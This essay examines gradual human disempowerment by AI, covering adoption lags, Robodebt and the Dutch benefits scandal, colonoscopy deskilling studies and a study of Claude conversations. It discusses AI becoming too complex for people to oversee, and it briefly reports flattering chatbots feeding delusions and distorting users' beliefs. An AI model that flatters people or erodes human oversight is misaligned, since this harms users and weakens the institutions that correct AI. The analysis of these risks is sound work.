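| 20 years | 100 million | 39 months | 19 |

If the adoption lag shrinks, AI would be much weaker when a slow failure begins, but that failure might begin in three years instead of twenty.

The assumption overstates how much AI can speed up adoption, because public consultations and union negotiations won't take half as long every nine months. If AI can't speed up half of the 20 years at all, the lag can't fall below 10 years, and prevailing capability is still at least 10,000 times the threshold.

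### Capability that nobody uses yet

While institutions hold back on adopting AI, the gap between what it can do and what they use it for grows. Researchers often call this unused capability an "overhang." If one barrier causes most of the overhang, removing that barrier can change a great deal at once.

Suppose an agency is ready to hand AI as many decisions as the law allows, but the law caps the share at 10%. AI could competently make 20% of the agency's decisions in 2027 and 90% in 2032. Lifting the cap in 2027 would raise the share handed over by 10 percentage points, while lifting it in 2032 would raise it by 80. Waiting until 2032 would replace what might have been five years of small steps with one large step, even though AI had improved gradually.

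Use of reasoning models rose this way when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A larger example comes from medicine. American doctors could hold appointments by video for years before 2020, but Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, paid for them only in limited circumstances. When the pandemic began, the government lifted most of the limits. Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. The rule change doesn't explain the whole increase, because patients also had a new reason to stay home, but without the change Medicare wouldn't have paid for most of those visits.

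AI vendors have good reason to look for barriers like these. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Each time a model improves in ways customers can't yet use, vendors have more to gain from removing the remaining barriers.

AI use won't necessarily rise suddenly just because AI can do more than it is used for. Doctors who switched to telemedicine only had to move a conversation onto a screen, while an agency that has never used AI would still have to rebuild its records and procedures after the law changed. The agencies most likely to change suddenly are those that have already done this work but officially use AI only for advice. If clerks at a benefits office already approve nearly every decision the system proposes, a minister could remove the approval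 step within a week.

### What Kulveit and colleagues imply about the threshold

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI could disempower people without any sudden jump in capability. They also expect the loss of influence to come mainly from machines that can outcompete people in "almost all societal functions." AI that could do that would be very capable, even if it developed through many small improvements.

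The paper distinguishes two economic outcomes, which probably require different levels of AI capability. In "relative disempowerment," people may stay rich, through investments or government payments, but AI makes a growing share of the decisions about how to use the economy's resources. This might require AI to be good only at office work and investment. In "absolute disempowerment," people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. AI would presumably have to run much of the physical economy too for this to happen.

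AI may already have passed some of the thresholds. Recommendation systems choose what billions of people see, and clerks and police officers have deferred to systems much cruder than today's. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 was already good enough to make officials unnecessary in routine cases. METR estimates that the original March 2023 version had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. A working week is almost 700 times as long. METR used different sets of tasks for the two figures, and the early gains were unusually easy. Even so, the best AI would already be far beyond that threshold, while most benefits offices still depend on their clerks.

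Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the adoption lag, but their argument suggests it would be short. If firms and states that resist AI soon lose to those that don't, institutions will adopt each kind of AI shortly after it becomes competitive. AI capability at the time of adoption would then be close to the level needed to compete.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor imply

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for AI to transform a field. In the lag model, this means that the lag begins only when AI reaches the threshold, and that it can be very long, or never end if a society decides to keep people in a role.

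If the normal-technology view is right about slow adoption, and AI keeps improving quickly, AI could be enormously capable by the time institutions rely on it. The view's proponents seem to accept at least part of this, because they describe the world of their original essay as one in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today." On this view, slow failure would start later and with stronger AI, which matters to anyone who finds the view reassuring about slow failure. Whether such AI could take over suddenly in the meantime is a separate question.

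The guide also says that because AI has its effects through deployment, people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development." The lag model gives a reason to care about that speed, because with a 20-year lag, lengthening the doubling time from 9 months to 12 reduces the multiple from 100 million to 1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these are multiples of a test score. They think many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a model that can do tasks a hundred times as long might have only slightly more influence over a ministry. That is a fair objection to treating the multiple as a measure of power, but officials would find it harder to check an AI adviser that understood their ministry's work far better than they did.

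### Robodebt

The claim that slow failure needs little capability is easiest to test on systems with almost none. From 2015, Australia's welfare department used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax office records (The New Daily, 2023). The tax records gave annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If people didn't supply other evidence, the scheme treated them as having earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights.

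Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the scheme calculates that she owes

13 × A$500 = A$6,500,

when in fact she owes nothing.

A pocket calculator can do the averaging that Robodebt relied on. Catherine Holmes, who led the later public inquiry, called averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to decide what people were entitled to, in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the department had built it into a process that could send letters far faster than staff could check them. Officials had looked into about 20,000 income mismatches a year before Robodebt, and by late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

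People did object, oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and settled only the cases of the people who had complained. Everyone else had to disprove their own debts, and many no longer had the payslips to do it. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes.

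The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

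### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's system was more sophisticated, but officials did more of the harm themselves. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the country's data protection regulator later found unlawful and discriminatory. Staff usually had no explanation for a family's high score.

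The authority read the law as "all or nothing", so parents who came under suspicion might have to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because they had left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill. Tens of thousands of parents were affected. Some lost their homes, and child protection services took more than a thousand children from affected families into care.

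Here too, warnings had little effect for years. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of parents, and one of its own lawyers advised that it had acted unlawfully in an important group of cases. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. So the courts, where parents would naturally turn for help, helped keep the policy going without relying on any algorithm.

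### Why neither case was permanent

Both governments eventually gave way. The Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone days before the Federal Court ruled against the scheme. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and canceled the averaged debts. After a change of government, the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) made 57 recommendations. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice," and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister's party won the election two months later, so voters' punishment was limited. The state began paying compensation.

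The two cases are good evidence that a government can harm hundreds of thousands of people with very simple technology, and that those people can object for years without success. The harm depended on legal authority, a large number of cases, and rules that left each family to fight alone, not on a system capable of outwitting anyone. A claimant facing a benefits office may therefore lose influence even when the AI involved has almost no capability.

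But humans kept control of the state in both cases. Ministers could have ended either scheme at any time and chose not to. Judges, journalists and members of parliament could also do their work without the system that had caused the harm, so they could eventually force a change. For a loss of control to be permanent, AI would have to weaken these institutions too, for example by deciding which appeals a judge reads or which complaints reach a member of parliament. The work of these institutions is far more varied than dividing an income by 26. If they relied on equally crude software, the failures would probably be obvious enough that people would take the work back.

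Low capability also helped to expose Robodebt. The system miscalculated debts, and a claimant with old payslips and a lawyer could prove it. A more capable system might make very few mistakes while enforcing a rule that most citizens opposed, and a court would have much less reason to stop it.

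## Does slow adoption keep people in control?

If institutions adopt AI more slowly, people lose influence later, but they may eventually lose just as much. On a logistic curve with an annual growth rate of r = 0.5, adoption takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. With r = 0.25, it takes about 18 years, and the ceiling is the same. The extra years protect people only if they use that time to lower the ceiling or make adoption easier to reverse.

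### Time to notice and respond

According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the steps between a new capability and its effect on society give individuals, companies and legislatures many chances to shape that effect. A benefits office could decline to buy a system, a court could restrict its use, and a later government could change the law.

Time is especially useful if nobody can predict the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis," in which flattering chatbots feed delusions, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had expected soon had not happened by September 2025. They add that a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo was very accurate about AI technology but not about its social effects, as he has conceded. If even good forecasters get this wrong, people will mostly learn about harm by seeing it. Slow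 adoption lets them see it while few institutions are affected.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that many jobs will turn into supervising AI, so that a growing share of human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, after which machines did much of the manual labor and people operated and monitored the machines. An institution that needed supervisors would still depend on people.

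A government that still needs people might not need many. If five supervisors replace 100 clerks, a minister who wants to enforce a cruel rule needs only five compliant people. The supervisors also have to understand the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Clerks who only sign off on decisions have little control even now.

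Jedlička gives another reason to expect a response. People act on their interpretation of events, even a mistaken one. For example, if customers believe a bank will fail, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect AI to reach a technological singularity, whether or not it ever does. If he is right, people may respond to gradual disempowerment before it has done much visible harm. But expectations can also speed up disempowerment, as in anticipatory disinvestment.

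### Why people might not go back

In the "relative disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich and rapid growth hides their loss of influence, so there may never be a crisis to respond to. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure, without any single year looking bad enough to make people stop the shift.

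Meanwhile, it becomes more expensive to leave. Suppose AI saves a benefits office $10 million a year. After one year, the office could go back fairly cheaply because many of its former clerks still live nearby and remember the job. Later, more of them have retired or moved, and more records exist only in the AI system's format. If the cost of going back grows by $8 million a year, a government that looks four years ahead will go back after t years only if the yearly harm from AI is greater than

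$10 million + ($8 million × t) / 4.

| Years of use | Cost of going back | Yearly harm that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 million | $12 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $80 million | $30 million |

Now suppose the harm starts at zero and grows by $1.5 million a year. In the seventh year it overtakes the saving, so the office would be better off if it had never adopted AI. By the tenth year the harm is $15 million. Going back would then gain the government $5 million a year, or $20 million over four years, but it would cost $80 million. The government therefore keeps a system that it would reject if it were choosing for the first time. If it looked 20 years ahead, it would go back, because the $100 million gain would exceed the cost.

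Slower adoption doesn't change this result. If the harm and the cost of going back both grow half as fast, the office reaches the same position after 20 years instead of ten. Slow adoption could even make going back harder, because people retire at the same rate however quickly an office adopts AI. An office that regrets a three-year handover can rehire most of its clerks, but after a 30-year handover, few people who remember the old job will still be working.

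These numbers are invented. The cost of going back might not keep rising, since better AI could help an office restore old records or train new clerks. But the example assumes that the government counts all the harm, when in practice claimants bear most of it and the office gets the saving.

### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals come to depend on AI is from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

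In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did on days without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before, though that difference could be due to chance.

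*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, cites this result as showing that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability, and mentions that the centers randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. But they did so only after AI arrived, so the drop from 28.4% to 22.4% compares two periods in which other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

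Other doctors have also questioned the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably still affect it, even after statistical adjustment. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics have also stressed in print that the doctors in the study found about as many advanced growths as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill.

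A better test would compare doctors who had used AI with similar doctors who never had. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect," λ, in this way. In simplified form,

λ = quality of unaided decisions after using AI − quality if they had never used AI.

A negative λ means deskilling. The Polish study had no group that never used AI, so it can't separate λ from the effects of the other changes that winter.

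Two other studies found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analyzed 4,712 patients at one center over three years and found that detection without AI held steady.

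The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different conditions, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

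Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less attentive. That seems more plausible than a loss of skill, since doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months. An institution could probably recover from inattention quite quickly if it had to work without AI.

A firm would find it harder to recover if its staff had never learned the job. *Brainrot* describes an experiment in which 52 novice programmers learned with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and those who had asked AI for help did worse when it was no longer available. How much people still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often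 they asked for help. Both experiments were short, but they add to the concern about firms hiring fewer juniors.

### Dependence in 1.5 million conversations

People can lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper counts a loss of skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

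They looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over personal decisions. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.)

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me."

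We can't work out how many people are affected from a rate per conversation alone. If every conversation carried the same 0.076% risk, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one severe case. But the cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, because they were more common when users were vulnerable or already dependent on AI.

*Who's in Charge* also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift toward riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, but the people who chose to rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

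The ratings support the view that people may welcome the steps by which they lose influence. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect this problem could easily miss it. But the study also supports the case that slow adoption helps keep people in control, since the researchers detected the rise and published their finding within about seven months. A ministry is much harder to study this way, because outsiders can't see its conversations and officials rarely rate them.

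The study mostly measures the potential for harm, and it considers each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a user's judgment declined over time. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. The study also didn't compare users with people who asked a friend for advice or asked nobody. Its prompts and rating criteria are public, so other AI companies could run the same analysis.

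### Policies for pace and reversibility

If slow adoption gives people enough time to respond, governments can safely remove barriers to useful AI. Keeping those barriers delays benefits such as better medical screening. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report on a trial that gave AI to randomly selected US veterans' facilities. Adenoma detection rates at those facilities rose by 4 percentage points, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. At that rate, doctors using AI would find adenomas in about 4,000 more patients per 100,000 colonoscopies.

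The health benefit is less certain than the detection benefit. Another analysis, of US health records, found that the rate of cancers between colonoscopies was nearly half that under earlier practice, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), but the analysis was observational. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer cases or deaths, and that AI detection leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps.

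Even if deskilling is real, patients may be better off with AI. If AI raises detection by 4 points when it is on, as in the veterans' trial, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in the Polish study, average detection rises as long as AI is off for fewer than 40% of colonoscopies. A hospital that depends on AI to find polyps gives it little influence over anything else. The main danger in removing barriers to adoption is that the same reform might speed up reliance on AI in courts or ministries, where dependence matters much more.

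Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposal is resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses so that it can absorb and repair harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they prefer this to restricting access to AI, because a restriction depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. AI has no chokepoint equivalent to scarce enriched uranium, and even with that advantage, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

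Resilience gives up few of AI's benefits but requires public money and a government able to spend it well. It is also better suited to sudden harm, such as a cyberattack, than to a slow loss of influence. Society would depend mainly on courts and journalists still able to work without AI to counter a slow loss, as it did with Robodebt.

If the main danger is that people can't go back, institutions should keep the ability to work without AI. Suppose the benefits office spends $2 million a year on clerks who decide some claims unaided and on records that people can read. Its yearly saving from AI falls to $8 million, but the cost of going back grows by $1 million a year instead of $8 million. In the tenth year, when the harm is $15 million, going back would gain $7 million a year, or $28 million over four years, and cost only $10 million. The government would then have good reason to go back,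 having spent $20 million over ten years to keep that option.

Practice alone may not preserve people's skills. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway, although AI may not have been the cause. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* recommends tools that delay help, give only partial hints, or ask people to try first. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback encouraging people to think about how they use an AI assistant made them hand over less of their thinking to it.

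Maintaining fallback capacity can also harm people. Based on the result of the veterans' trial, a hospital that switched off AI for a tenth of its colonoscopies to keep doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 400 more patients per 100,000. Doctors could practice on recorded colonoscopies instead. A benefits office could have clerks decide old claims again without seeing the AI's answer, which wouldn't delay anyone's payment.

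A government could also deliberately slow reliance on AI in a few institutions. The strongest candidates are the institutions that correct others, such as courts, parliaments, election authorities and auditors, because a society that loses them may be unable to repair anything else. Armies are another candidate, but military rivalry makes slowing their reliance much riskier. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably value deliberate slowing more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Slowing alone would give people more time to find one.

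Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extraordinary government action apply only weakly to such limits. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law that kept judges responsible for their own legal reasoning would act on harm that hasn't happened yet, but it would restrict the government rather than AI companies, and a parliament could pass it in the usual way.

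The rule would make service slower and lead to more human error. Bail judges, for instance, often do worse when they overrule an algorithm, and defendants suffer for those mistakes. These drawbacks would grow as AI improved, and so would the pressure to drop the rule all at once. A legislature could make that less likely by letting courts use AI for one task at a time, and by requiring each court to show that it could still do the task without AI before moving on to the next.
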